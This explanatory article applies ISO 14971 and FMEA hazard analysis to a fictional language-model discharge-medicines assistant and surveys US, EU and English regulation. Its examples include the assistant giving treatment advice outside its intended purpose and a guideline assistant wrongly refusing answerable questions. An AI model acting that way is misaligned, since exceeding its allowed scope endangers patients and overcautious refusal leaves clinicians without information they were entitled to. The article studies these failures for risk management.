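# Hazard analysis of language models in clinical software with ISO 14971 and FMEA

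## What do ISO 14971 and FMEA ask a manufacturer to do?

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. A manufacturer following it works out how its product could injure someone, estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be, reduces the risks that are too large, and keeps collecting evidence after the product is on sale. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a worksheet method that manufacturers often use as part of this process. A team lists the ways each part of a product can fail, traces each failure to its effects, and scores it.

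Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* says that structured methods such as FMEA came into product development after the Second World War, largely through aviation, aerospace and worries about nuclear power plants. ISO 14971 followed in 2000. The current text is the third edition, ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), which ISO confirmed without change in March 2025. A companion report explains how to apply it, and India has adopted that report word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023). Guidance specific to machine learning has reached its final draft as SIST's *Medical devices* (2026). It adds no new process or requirements, so a language model in a hospital's software goes through the same steps as an infusion pump.

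### A discharge-medicines assistant

As an example, a fictional assistant reads a patient's prescription record when the patient leaves hospital and drafts plain-language instructions on which medicines to take, how much, and how often. A nurse or pharmacist checks each draft before the patient gets it. Staff can also ask the assistant questions about what the record contains. Its intended purpose is limited to these two functions and excludes advice on treatment. It produces 200,000 drafts a year, of which 4,000 include a medicine taken once a week, such as methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis.

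The assistant fails in two ways. In the dose case, it writes "daily" in its draft where the record has "weekly", and a patient who takes methotrexate every day can die. In the scope case, a nurse asks about a patient who is due for a procedure, and the assistant advises stopping the patient's anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. This answer is an out-of-scope output even if stopping the drug is right for that patient, because it is a treatment decision.

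Both failures result from how a language model writes. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, based on the text so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. For the assistant, the starting text is the prescription record plus an instruction to write a leaflet. Unlike a conventional program, the assistant doesn't copy the dosing frequency from a database field. Instead, the word "weekly" in the record makes "weekly" far more probable than "daily" at the right point in the draft, so the software nearly always picks the correct word.

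The software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. If the model gives "water" a probability of 90% and "food" 10% after "Take this tablet with", about one run in ten will say "food". Developers can make likely tokens even more likely by lowering a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the 10% falls to about 1.2%. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but identical prompts can still give different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and rounding in the arithmetic can vary slightly with the batch. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first, and the model then generates the rest of the text from a different token. A temperature of zero also doesn't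 make the text correct. If the most probable token is wrong, the model makes the same mistake every time.

### Harm, hazard and the two probabilities

ISO 14971 defines its terms more strictly than ordinary speech does. Harm means injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. The definition is intentionally broad, and ISO counts unreasonable psychological stress, for example after a false positive diagnosis, as damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Severity measures the possible consequences, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

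This vocabulary fits software a little awkwardly. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, points out that incorrect information harms people only through a chain of causes, so many companies define "hazard" more narrowly. Christian Kaestner, who helps to write the standard for medical device software, makes a similar point for Medical Device HQ, that strictly speaking, software contributes to a sequence of events leading to harm. ISO leaves the choice to the manufacturer, and its own examples of hazards include incorrect information from a measurement. If incorrect information counts as a hazard, the assistant's two cases look like this.

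| | Dose case | Scope case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Incorrect dosing information | Treatment advice outside the intended purpose |
| Sequence of events | Draft turns "weekly" into "daily"; reviewer misses it | Nurse asks about a coming procedure; assistant advises stopping the anticoagulant; staff act on the advice |
| Hazardous situation | Patient holds an instruction to take a weekly medicine daily | Patient goes without the anticoagulant though no prescriber has decided it |
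| Harm | Methotrexate poisoning, possibly death | Stroke or another clot |

The probability of harm, P, can be split at the third row into two factors, so that P = P1 × P2. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it leads to harm. ISO 14971 does not require this split, but it helps because P1 and P2 depend on different things.

The Bureau of Indian Standards gives the example of a mains wire under the cover of a device. The insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off the wire (0.1), the user connects the device and turns it on (0.1), and the user removes the cover (0.1). If these events are independent, the probability of all four is P1 = 10⁻⁵. The user may then touch the wire and feel discomfort (P2 = 0.1), suffer a burn (0.01) or die (0.001). This one hazardous situation therefore carries three risks, and multiplying P1 by each P2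 gives their probabilities of harm as 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸.

For the assistant, P1 = g × m. The output error rate, g, is the share of outputs of a specified kind that contain a specified error. In this example, it is the share of drafts with a weekly medicine that say "daily". The review miss rate, m, is the share of those erroneous drafts that the nurse or pharmacist lets through. P2 depends on factors outside the software, such as whether the patient follows the leaflet or already knows that the tablets are weekly, and how many days pass before somebody notices the error.

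### The process in order

Before anyone lists a hazard, top management writes a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the team turns the policy into criteria in a risk management plan. The Bureau of Indian Standards advises setting the criteria before seeing any results, since the team might otherwise bend the criteria to fit them. The plan goes into the risk file, the set of records in which a reader must be able to trace each hazard to its analysis, evaluation, controls and remaining risk.

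The manufacturer then documents the intended purpose, which typically covers the medical indication, the patients, the users, the setting and the operating principle. It also documents reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but that readily predictable human behaviour can produce. Such misuse can be deliberate. In one example from the Bureau of Indian Standards, usability tests of a single-use device showed that users understood the warning against reuse but that some would probably reuse the device anyway, so the risks of reuse stayed in the analysis. It is at least as predictable that a nurse will type a question about treatment into a box meant for questions about the record, so the scope case belongs in the file even if the assistant's instructions for use forbid such questions.

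The manufacturer next identifies the characteristics of the product that affect safety, and uses these to identify hazards. For this step, the Bureau of Indian Standards suggests asking, among other things, whether clinicians use the device's output to decide on clinical action and whether the device has a degree of autonomy. Both questions suit the assistant well. ISO requires the manufacturer to identify known and foreseeable hazards in normal and fault conditions, and to work out the sequences of events that could turn each hazard into a hazardous situation.

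In risk estimation, the manufacturer assigns each hazardous situation a severity and a probability of harm. Van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group behind the standard, warns against recording only the worst outcome, because a milder harm can carry more risk if it is much more common. Most teams sort probabilities into levels. One five-level scale from the Bureau of Indian Standards runs from "frequent" (10⁻³ and above) to "improbable" (below 10⁻⁶). The levels between them, "probable", "occasional" and "remote", each cover a tenfold range.

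A probability on such a scale needs a denominator, such as uses, devices, hours or patients. Suppose the dose case harms one patient a year. The probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶ ("remote") if the team counts all 200,000 drafts, but 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ ("probable", two levels higher) if it counts only the 4,000 drafts in which the error can happen. Either denominator is defensible, but the file has to state which one the team used, and the acceptability criteria have to use the same one.

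Manufacturers often lack good data, especially for a new product. In that case, the Bureau of Indian Standards prefers a qualitative level set by expert judgment to a precise-looking number with high uncertainty. If nobody can estimate the probability, ISO has the manufacturer list the possible consequences and continue the analysis based on severity. Software teams commonly start by setting the probability of a software failure to 1.

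In risk evaluation, the manufacturer compares each risk estimate with the criteria in the plan, often with a matrix. The matrix below uses three severity levels and three probability levels from the Bureau of Indian Standards. The decisions in the cells are invented examples for the assistant.

| Probability of harm | Negligible (slight injury or none) | Moderate (reversible or minor injury) | Significant (death or loss of function) |
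|---|---|---|---|
| High (likely several times in the product's lifetime) | Investigate further | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Medium (likely a few times) | Acceptable | Investigate further | Unacceptable |
| Low (not likely in the product's lifetime) | Acceptable | Acceptable | Investigate further |

The dose case is in the right-hand column, where under these criteria even a low probability is not enough to make the risk acceptable. Another manufacturer could mark the bottom cell of that column "acceptable" and still conform to the standard, because each manufacturer chooses the number of levels, the boundaries between them and the rating in each cell. ISO sets no universal limit, on the grounds that devices vary too much and that laws, customs and perceptions of risk differ from place to place. But the criteria have to take account of regulations, relevant standards, the state of the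 art and the known concerns of patients and clinicians, and van Vroonhoven stresses that a chart by itself does not amount to criteria.

The manufacturer must control any unacceptable risk, in a fixed order of preference: inherently safe design, then protective measures, and last information for safety, including training. ISO gives this order because design solutions tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail or people can bypass them, and users may not follow a warning. The Bureau of Indian Standards gives an example of each for a mechanical ventilator: a blower that cannot deliver high pressure, an over-pressure valve, and an instruction to use only the manufacturer's breathing hose. The manufacturer verifies separately that each control is in the product and that it works.

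The manufacturer evaluates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls, against the same criteria. If it is still too high and further control is not practicable, the manufacturer may consider whether the medical benefits outweigh it. Commercial advantage does not count as a benefit. The manufacturer also checks whether any control has created new hazards or made an existing risk worse, and confirms that it has dealt with every hazardous situation on the list.

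Then the manufacturer weighs all the residual risks together against the product's benefits, since risks that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable in combination. Elahi (2022), who advises the device maker Medtronic on risk, notes in *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices* that the overall risk can't be calculated by simply adding up the individual risks, and suggests, among other methods, comparing the product with a very similar device already on the market. The manufacturer must disclose the significant residual risks to users in the accompanying documentation.

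Before release, authorized reviewers check whether the team has carried out the plan and record their findings as the risk management report. After release, the manufacturer has to actively collect information from users, people who install and maintain the product, suppliers and public sources. Suppliers include third-party software vendors, so a company that builds its assistant on another firm's language model should also collect information from that firm. If the information reveals a new hazard or shows that an earlier risk estimate no longer holds, the manufacturer reviews the risk file and considers what to do about the copies already in use.

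### The FMEA worksheet

An FMEA is narrower in scope. The team breaks the product down into items and considers what happens if each one fails. In Elahi's templates, each failure mode (a specific way a function can go wrong) has its own row. The main columns are below, with entries for the dose case.

| Column | Entry for the dose case |
|---|---|
| Item and function | Draft writer: states each medicine's dose and frequency as recorded |
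| Failure mode | States "daily" where the record says "weekly" |
| Causes | The model picks a wrong token; the record words the frequency ambiguously |
| Local effect | The draft contains a wrong frequency |
| End effect | The leaflet contains it too, if the reviewer misses it |
| System effect | The patient takes a weekly medicine every day |
| Existing mitigations | Check by a nurse or pharmacist |
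| Safety impact | Yes |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | A score from 1 to 5 for each |
| RPN | The product of the three scores |
| Additional mitigations | Whatever the team decides to add, followed by a second set of scores |

The last step of the scoring is the risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability

On Elahi's scales, severity runs from 1 (at most inconvenience or temporary discomfort) to 5 (death), and occurrence runs from 1 (below 10⁻⁶) to 5 (10⁻³ and above). A higher detectability score means that a failure is harder to detect, from 1 (someone is almost certain to catch it) to 5 (nobody can detect it). The highest possible RPN is therefore 125, though other worksheets use ten-point scales and go up to 1,000.

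A failure mode with scores of 5, 2 and 3 gets an RPN of 30, which falls in the second of Elahi's three bands (1–12, 13–52 and 53–125). In the top band, the team has to lower the RPN by adding provisions that compensate for the failure. In the two lower bands, the team must still reduce the RPN as far as possible if the safety column shows that the failure can hurt someone. The bands mainly set the order in which the team works on failures, and only roughly, because the three scores are ranks and multiplying ranks has well-known faults.

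Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) adds a criticality rating to each row of an FMEA, usually by combining severity with how often the failure mode occurs. Elahi's software template also has a criticality column, but its ratings come from a lookup table of severity and detectability, without occurrence. A fatal failure that nobody can detect gets the top rating of 3, and one that someone is almost certain to catch gets a 2. Leaving out occurrence has some appeal for software, where it is usually the hardest of the three scores to justify.

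### Harm without a failure

FMEA starts from the failure of a part and traces its effect on the whole. Hazard analysis can also start from a harm and work back to its causes. For example, a team might ask how a patient came to have methotrexate poisoning. The assistant may have written "daily" and the reviewer missed it, the prescriber may have entered "daily" in the record and the assistant copied it, or the patient may have misread a correct leaflet. An FMEA of the assistant would start from the first of these, because only that one begins with a failure of the assistant. ISO recommends working back from harm as a useful starting point but cautions that it is not a thorough analysis, and expects manufacturers to combine complementary techniques.

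ISO 14971 covers harm from a product that is working as designed, which FMEA tends to miss. The faithfully copied error is one example. Medical Device HQ's *FMEA vs ISO 14971* gives the example of a urinary catheter, which can cause an infection even when it is sterile, undamaged and correctly used. Worksheets like Elahi's do consider harm, with a column for safety impact and a severity scale that ends in death, although the same article says that FMEA leaves harm out altogether. But their occurrence score rates how often the failure happens, and they have no column for P2, the probability that a patient who is exposed to the hazard is harmed. An RPN therefore cannot replace the risk estimate that ISO 14971 requires.

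The Bureau of Indian Standards notes two more limits. First, FMEA generally considers one fault at a time. The dose case requires two, a wrong draft and a missed check, and the worksheet can account for the second only through the detection score. Second, the team needs to know in some detail how the product is built. A language model has no separate part for dosing frequency that a team could enter on a row, so the rows have to describe functions instead.

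The wording of each function in the FMEA worksheet determines whether the team counts out-of-scope advice as a failure. If the team writes "answers staff questions", then fluent and clinically sound advice to stop an anticoagulant fulfils the function, and there is no failure to score. The same advice is a failure mode if the team writes "answers staff questions about the prescription record". The narrower wording has to come from the statement of intended purpose, which the manufacturer writes before starting the worksheet.

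## Which rules and guidance cover language models in clinical software?

A product's intended purpose also affects whether device law applies to it. In the EU and Great Britain, software is a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, regardless of the technology it uses. A dose checker sold to the public or to clinicians is a device, but a general chatbot built on the same model does not become one just because a doctor asks it about a drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar view. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's account of a recent agency paper, quotes the FDA as writing that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

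ISO 14971 doesn't mention language models, but the process it describes isn't specific to any technology. Device makers follow it because the law requires them to manage risk, and following the standard is the usual way to show that they have. In Great Britain this duty lasts for the whole life of the product, and *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, published by the UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), lists ISO 14971 among the standards that manufacturers typically use to meet it.

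In 2016 the US Congress removed certain clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device, an exemption that could cover some language-model products. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), CITI Program and Frier Levitt summarize. The table applies these criteria to the assistant's drafts and to an imaginary version that the manufacturer sells for treatment advice. The entries are one reading, not FDA decisions.

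| Criterion | Drafting leaflets | Advising on treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Does not process medical images or signals | Met | Met |
| Works with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references | Met, since the source is the prescription record | Doubtful, since the model may answer from its training text without any identifiable reference |
| Supports a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it | Doubtful, since the draft is an instruction for a patient | Depends on the wording; "stop the anticoagulant" comes close to directing |
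| Lets the clinician independently review the basis of a recommendation | Met if the record is on screen beside the draft | Not met unless the assistant shows its grounds |

The revised guidance is somewhat more permissive. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that the FDA now more explicitly accepts software that gives a single recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that the agency has in the past treated software that helps with clinical documentation as administrative support, which would not need to meet the criteria. But Covington finds it unclear how the FDA views the whole range of such tools. Decision support for patients and caregivers is generally a device. A leaflet that a nurse approves and a patient then follows at home does not fit clearly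 into either category. The example assumes that the manufacturer takes the cautious course and treats the assistant as a device everywhere.

### The machine-learning guidance leaves language models out

ISO (2026) published the final version of its newest guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, ISO/TS 24971-2:2026, in June 2026. Its scope excludes devices that employ large language models or generative AI, but the assistant's manufacturer still has to follow ISO 14971 itself.

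For other machine-learning devices, the specification goes through ISO 14971 clause by clause and adds points to consider. *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), from the certification and consulting organization NSF, describes a 15-row table as the specification's most practically valuable part. Each row links a hazard to a foreseeable sequence of events, a hazardous situation, a harm and possible controls. The rows cover problems such as poor data, bias, overtrust by users, and overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely and does badly on new data. The specification also grades autonomy on six levels, from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning, and treats post-release retraining and continuous learning as separate cases.

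ISO's final draft also separates the acceptance criteria for a model from the criteria for acceptable risk. A minimum share of correct dosing frequencies on test records would be an acceptance criterion for the assistant. Meeting it would not show that the remaining errors are tolerable, because that depends on how they affect patients. The draft advises teams to set the acceptance criteria at the start, as they do the risk criteria. It also recommends that the team include people who understand model development, IT, algorithm testing, software validation, usability and the clinical workflow.

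NSF calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky". Language models are machine-learning models trained on data, so they fall under the specification's own definition, and NSF considers the exclusion self-contradictory on a strict reading. That goes a little too far, since a scope can exclude part of what a definition covers. Hybrid systems pose a more serious problem. NSF's examples include classifiers built on foundation models (large general-purpose models used as a base for other products) and language models whose output is restricted to a few labels.

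Suppose the manufacturer redesigned the assistant so that the model only picks a dosing frequency from a fixed list, and ordinary code puts it into the leaflet. The device would still use a language model, so the exclusion would apply as written. But the task would now be classification, with one correct answer per medicine, and much of the guidance would fit it well. NSF advises manufacturers of such products to decide for themselves whether the guidance applies and to justify that decision in the risk file.

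The committee gives no reason for the exclusion in the scope or in the introduction to the final draft, although the introduction lists generative AI among the deep-learning technologies in use. A plausible reason is that language models fit the guidance's assumptions badly, but this is an inference from NSF's description of the content. By that description, the guidance assumes a model with a limited set of outputs, a definable correct answer, testable acceptance criteria and inputs that don't vary much. A discharge leaflet, however, can be right in many different wordings, and staff can type anything into the question box.

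Including them would not have settled the hardest questions. NSF points out that the specification lists concerns for manufacturers but rarely shows how serious each one is or how to measure it. For example, it mentions sample sizes and thresholds for detecting drift but doesn't develop either.

The specification's predecessor is AAMI TIR34971:2023, a report from the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation that also has a British edition, BS/AAMI 34971. For three years it was the closest the field had to consensus guidance. The Johner Institute now advises reading the ISO specification instead, especially as a checklist, but NSF warns against using it as one. For a language-model product, the specification is probably best used as a list of prompts for the hazard analysis. Its row on overtrust is relevant to the assistant, because a nurse who has seen hundreds of correct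 drafts may read the next one less carefully.

### What a UK workshop found missing

On 28 February 2025, more than a year before ISO excluded language models, the MHRA held a virtual workshop on hallucinations as part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which regulators and companies examine real products together. Participants from industry, clinical practice, regulation and research considered ISO 14971 and BS/AAMI 34971 a useful foundation, but wanted further guidance on judging how serious a hallucination is, how often hallucinations happen and whether they affect care. They also discussed setting a maximum hallucination rate before approval and monitoring the rate afterwards. Their views are not formal MHRA policy.

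According to the workshop report, current risk frameworks do not account for how well users can detect hallucinations, or for the context in which people use the text. This criticism is too strong for ISO 14971, because the review miss rate, m, is already a factor in P1. FMEA also has a detection score. But manufacturers lack a method for estimating m when the error is in a fluent leaflet that looks like all the others.

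The participants also discussed omissions, which a team can easily miss if it focuses on invented content. In a case study, a clinical guideline assistant from the company AutoMedica produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, but in 35 of them it wrongly replied that it could not answer. The unmodified GPT-4o model produced 6 major hallucinations in 80 tests and no wrong refusals. AutoMedica later worked to reduce the omissions. Some participants argued that missing information can do as much harm as false information, particularly when the clinician doesn't know anything is missing.

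Workshop participants discussed out-of-scope outputs as "function creep". The workshop report describes answers that are factually accurate but come from the model's general knowledge and fall outside the product's intended scope. It calls them "faithfulness hallucinations", which is confusing because the statements may be true. The advice to stop an anticoagulant is an example. The group thought regulation overlooked this problem and asked for clearer guidance on how users can recognize a product's limits.

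Some members proposed sorting uses into no-go areas, caution zones and safe zones. They put clinical documentation and summarizing in the caution zone and patient engagement in the safe zone. The assistant summarizes a clinical record for a patient to read, so it could go in either. A wrong methotrexate instruction has the same severity in both zones, which is a good reason not to use these categories in place of a hazard analysis.

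### United States

The FDA has no final guidance on generative AI in medical devices. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, which covers design, development, deployment, maintenance and the content of marketing submissions, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The Johner Institute found little specific to AI in the draft's risk management section. The FDA has placed the final version on the B-list, the lower of two tiers in a priority list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Until the guidance is final, the assistant's manufacturer has to rely mainly on the general requirements for devices.

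The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI in November 2024 and again in November 2025. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper states that it is not draft or final guidance and does not set expectations for evidence, but it is the best available indication of what American reviewers may come to look for in a hazard analysis.

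The paper places each software function on two axes. The first is the activity, which ranges from giving non-directive information, through giving information that directs an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to full autonomy. The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output. In FDA examples reported by Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting basal insulin ranks high, although both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive.

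Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes to probability and severity in ISO 14971. The match for severity is good, but the activity axis captures only part of the probability. More autonomy gives people fewer chances to stop a wrong output, which would raise m for the assistant, but it does not affect the output error rate, g. Two assistants at the same point on the FDA's grid could differ a hundredfold in how often they write "daily" for "weekly", so a manufacturer would still need a separate estimate of g for the risk file.

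Several of the FDA's questions apply to the assistant. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk, because patients are less able to judge an output. It also raises the possibility that a conversation begins with general information and becomes more directive. A nurse might first ask when a patient last received an anticoagulant, then whether the procedure is a problem, and then what to do. Only the first question is clearly about the record, but each is a small step from the last, so a hazard analysis that considers questions one at a time would miss the shift toward advice.

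The FDA's proposed tests correspond closely to both of the assistant's failures. According to Innolitics, they include calculating doses from body weight and kidney function, and staying within scope when users try to push the product out of it. Refusing too much also counts as a failure. The manufacturer would test the finished product, not the foundation model alone. Lenz notes that the paper does not discuss how manufacturers should first write the design requirements from which they derive acceptance criteria.

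Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper does not settle which functions are devices. The FDA's device rules require no hazard analysis for software that meets all four exemption criteria. The software's maker can still follow ISO 14971 voluntarily, and a hospital can make that a condition of purchase.

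### European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), no harmonized standard deals specifically with machine learning, so the general duties apply. According to the Johner Institute, the main ones are that a manufacturer must write a precise intended purpose, validate the device against it, apply risk management during development, and design the software for repeatability, reliability and performance. The repeatability requirement is hard to meet for a product that may answer the same prompt differently each time. In the hazard analysis, the team has to allow for the product producing a correct draft from a record in testing and a wrong one from the same record on the ward.

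The AI Act adds a second set of duties for most medical devices that use AI. A device is "high-risk" under the Act if its approval involves a notified body, an outside organization that certifies devices. Article 9 requires high-risk devices to have a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life and covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Much of this repeats ISO 14971, but Article 9 also covers risks to fundamental rights. The assistant's team might therefore need to consider whether its leaflets are less accurate for one ethnic group than for another, even if the difference injures nobody.

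These duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The original date was 2 August 2027, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* attributes the delay to missing standards, guidance and certification capacity. The Commission will also be able to limit AI Act requirements that duplicate device law. The standard for Article 9, prEN 18228, is still a draft, so a manufacturer writing a risk file today can prepare for the Article but doesn't yet have a settled method to follow.

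The MDR does not cover software that is not a medical device, and such software does not become high-risk by this route. It can still be high-risk if its use is on the Act's separate list of stand-alone systems, which includes emergency patient triage. The duties for systems on that list start on 2 December 2027.

### England

England has clinical safety standards that apply to health IT whether or not the product is a medical device. DCB0129 is for manufacturers, and DCB0160 is for the hospitals and other care organizations that use their systems. Both require the organization to assess the risks to patients and document how it will manage them. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains that the manufacturer must keep a hazard log, appoint a clinical safety officer and write a clinical safety case report. DCB0129 and ISO 14971 both apply to a medical device that is part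 of a health IT system, such as a drug interaction checker in prescribing software. The DCB standards do not apply to software inside a physical device such as an insulin pump, or to stand-alone device software outside a health IT system.

The assistant works inside the hospital's record system, so its manufacturer needs both an ISO 14971 and a DCB0129 analysis. Much of the work for one can be reused in the other, though DCB0129 covers only harm to patients. The manufacturer can keep its ISO 14971 file private apart from the residual risks, but it must give the hospital its DCB0129 safety case report.

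The hospital then does its own analysis under DCB0160. This could reveal causes that the manufacturer cannot know about, such as a ward where one pharmacist checks every draft on a Sunday, or a local habit of writing "Mon" for a tablet taken each Monday. The first would affect P1 through m, and the second through g.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must currently "have regard to" the existing versions of the standards, a weaker duty than compliance. However, NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes them as legally required. Recent laws allow a stricter duty and extend it to IT suppliers, and future versions of the standards are likely to use these powers.

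According to the same review, the current standards, from 2018, do not deal adequately with AI or with ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. All 11 focus groups in 2025 named AI governance as a gap. NHS England closed its consultation on the standards on 11 September 2026. UK device regulation is also due to change. On 6 October, the government accepted every recommendation of a national commission (Bone, 2026, *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*).

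### Does the analysis have to start from the intended purpose?

All of these regimes depend heavily on the manufacturer's account of what the product is for. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) describe the usual process under the MDR as "forward-walking", in which the manufacturer fixes the intended use, estimates the risks of that use, controls them and monitors the result. They argue that intended use is the wrong starting point for a language model because it is not stable enough to support the later steps.

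Onitiu and colleagues describe an imaginary tool that helps general practitioners decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 for suspected lung cancer. One doctor asks it to look for signs of cancer in an X-ray. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and it answers that too. They conclude that the tool has acquired a new intended use, covering patients with any kind of lung disease.

They also see a difficulty in risk control. If the tool invents symptoms of pneumonia that are not in a patient's notes, the manufacturer might train it further on human feedback. This training can suppress the errors that reviewers notice, but plausible invented symptoms may remain, and the training also improves the tool at tasks it was never meant to do. Scoring is also hard. If the manufacturer cannot estimate a probability and ranks every hallucination by its worst possible harm, the whole product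 looks unacceptable, but ranking hallucinations low because they are inherent in the technology underestimates the dangerous ones.

Finally, they argue that new uses and failures appear after release. This argument is only partly right. They describe models learning new conditions from real-world data, but a deployed model normally keeps the same weights until somebody updates it, and it retains information from a prompt only while that text is in its context. New uses are more likely to come from users discovering what the product can already do, or from a new version of the model.

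Their alternative is "backward-walking", in which the manufacturer first explores what the model can do within a type of task, such as answering questions, and which uses follow from that. It then works out which questions the product should handle, how users need to phrase them, what drawbacks each control has elsewhere, and which risks it can only monitor at scale. The manufacturer derives the intended use from this work. Onitiu and colleagues present their method as a complement to the existing process, which they accept is iterative.

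ISO 14971 already covers much of what they ask for. A question about an abscess is reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the manufacturer has to analyse it without treating it as an intended use. In law, the manufacturer's statement defines the intended purpose, and a user's prompt does not change it. The standard's checks after each control and after release make the process iterative, and the standard does not prevent the manufacturer from narrowing the intended purpose after a bad test result and starting again.

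But the argument has force here, because the team can only re-examine what somebody has put into the loop. The assistant's team might foresee questions about stopping an anticoagulant because nurses often face that decision. It might not foresee a nurse asking whether a tablet can be crushed for a feeding tube, or what dose would suit a child. A conventional dose calculator has no field for such questions, but the assistant will probably answer all of them, and the first sign of the problem could be an incident report.

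The most useful part of the backward method is therefore the exploration before the manufacturer settles the intended purpose. The team could put a wide range of clinical questions to the assistant and record which ones it answers. For each kind of question, the team would then decide whether to bring the function into scope and validate it, block it, or analyse it as foreseeable misuse. This fits within ISO 14971 and gives the team a better list of hazards to start from. Onitiu and colleagues argue from an imagined product and do not test whether the method finds hazards that a conventional team would miss. A manufacturer might also use the method to justify a broad intended purpose because the model performs well at many things. That would conflict with the precision that the MDR requires, and each added function would need its own evidence.

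## How are the hazards of a language-model feature identified?

ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to identify hazards but does not prescribe a method. One workable procedure has four steps: state the intended purpose, split the feature into functions, identify how each function can fail, and trace each failure to a hazardous situation and a harm. Most teams will repeat these steps, because a failure found in the third step can show that the purpose statement was too vague.

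### Stating the purpose and splitting the feature

For the first step there is a fill-in template in IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. It has slots for the medical purpose, condition, patients, users, setting, contraindications, inputs and outputs, and for how the output contributes to the final clinical decision. For the assistant, the result might be:

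> The assistant is software that nurses and pharmacists use on hospital wards to prepare medicine instructions for patients who are leaving hospital. It drafts the instructions from the patient's prescription record and answers staff questions about what the record contains. A nurse or pharmacist checks each draft before the patient gets it. The assistant is not intended for treatment advice.

The disease field stays blank, which IMDRF allows. IMDRF also warns against very general or open-ended wording, so "supports staff with discharge medicines" would be too general.

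The second step divides the feature by what happens to the information.

| Function | In the assistant |
|---|---|
| Retrieve | The software fetches the prescription record and puts it into the prompt |
| Generate | The model writes a draft or an answer |
| Display | The software shows the text to the member of staff |
| Review | A nurse or pharmacist checks the draft and corrects it |
| File | The software saves the approved leaflet in the patient's record and prints it |

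Review is a human task, but it belongs in the table because the product relies on it. Only drafts go through all five functions. An answer to a staff question goes from the screen straight to the nurse who asked, and no second person checks it. The question box is therefore less protected than the leaflets, although the leaflets may look more serious.

### Asking what can go wrong

IMDRF describes the hazards of software as mostly hazards of information, which can be wrong, missing, late or inappropriate. The team can start by asking how each of the five functions could fail in each of these four ways, which gives twenty questions. In "retrieve", information is late if the software fetches the record before the doctor's last change, so the draft includes a medicine that the doctor has just stopped. In "display", information is missing if the end of a long draft is off the screen and the reviewer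 doesn't scroll. In "file", information is wrong if the software saves the first draft instead of the corrected one. The model makes no mistake in any of these examples, so testing the model alone would not find them.

A list of risk types is useful for a second pass. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes six: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability when the product or its surroundings change, and adversarial misuse. Bias and instability are easy to miss in a single draft because they only appear across many drafts or between two versions of the product.

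IMDRF adds questions about the people involved. One is whether the user has enough time to review the basis of the output, which a nurse discharging several patients at once may not. Another is whether the output is the only information the next person needs to act, as it often is for a patient at home with a leaflet.

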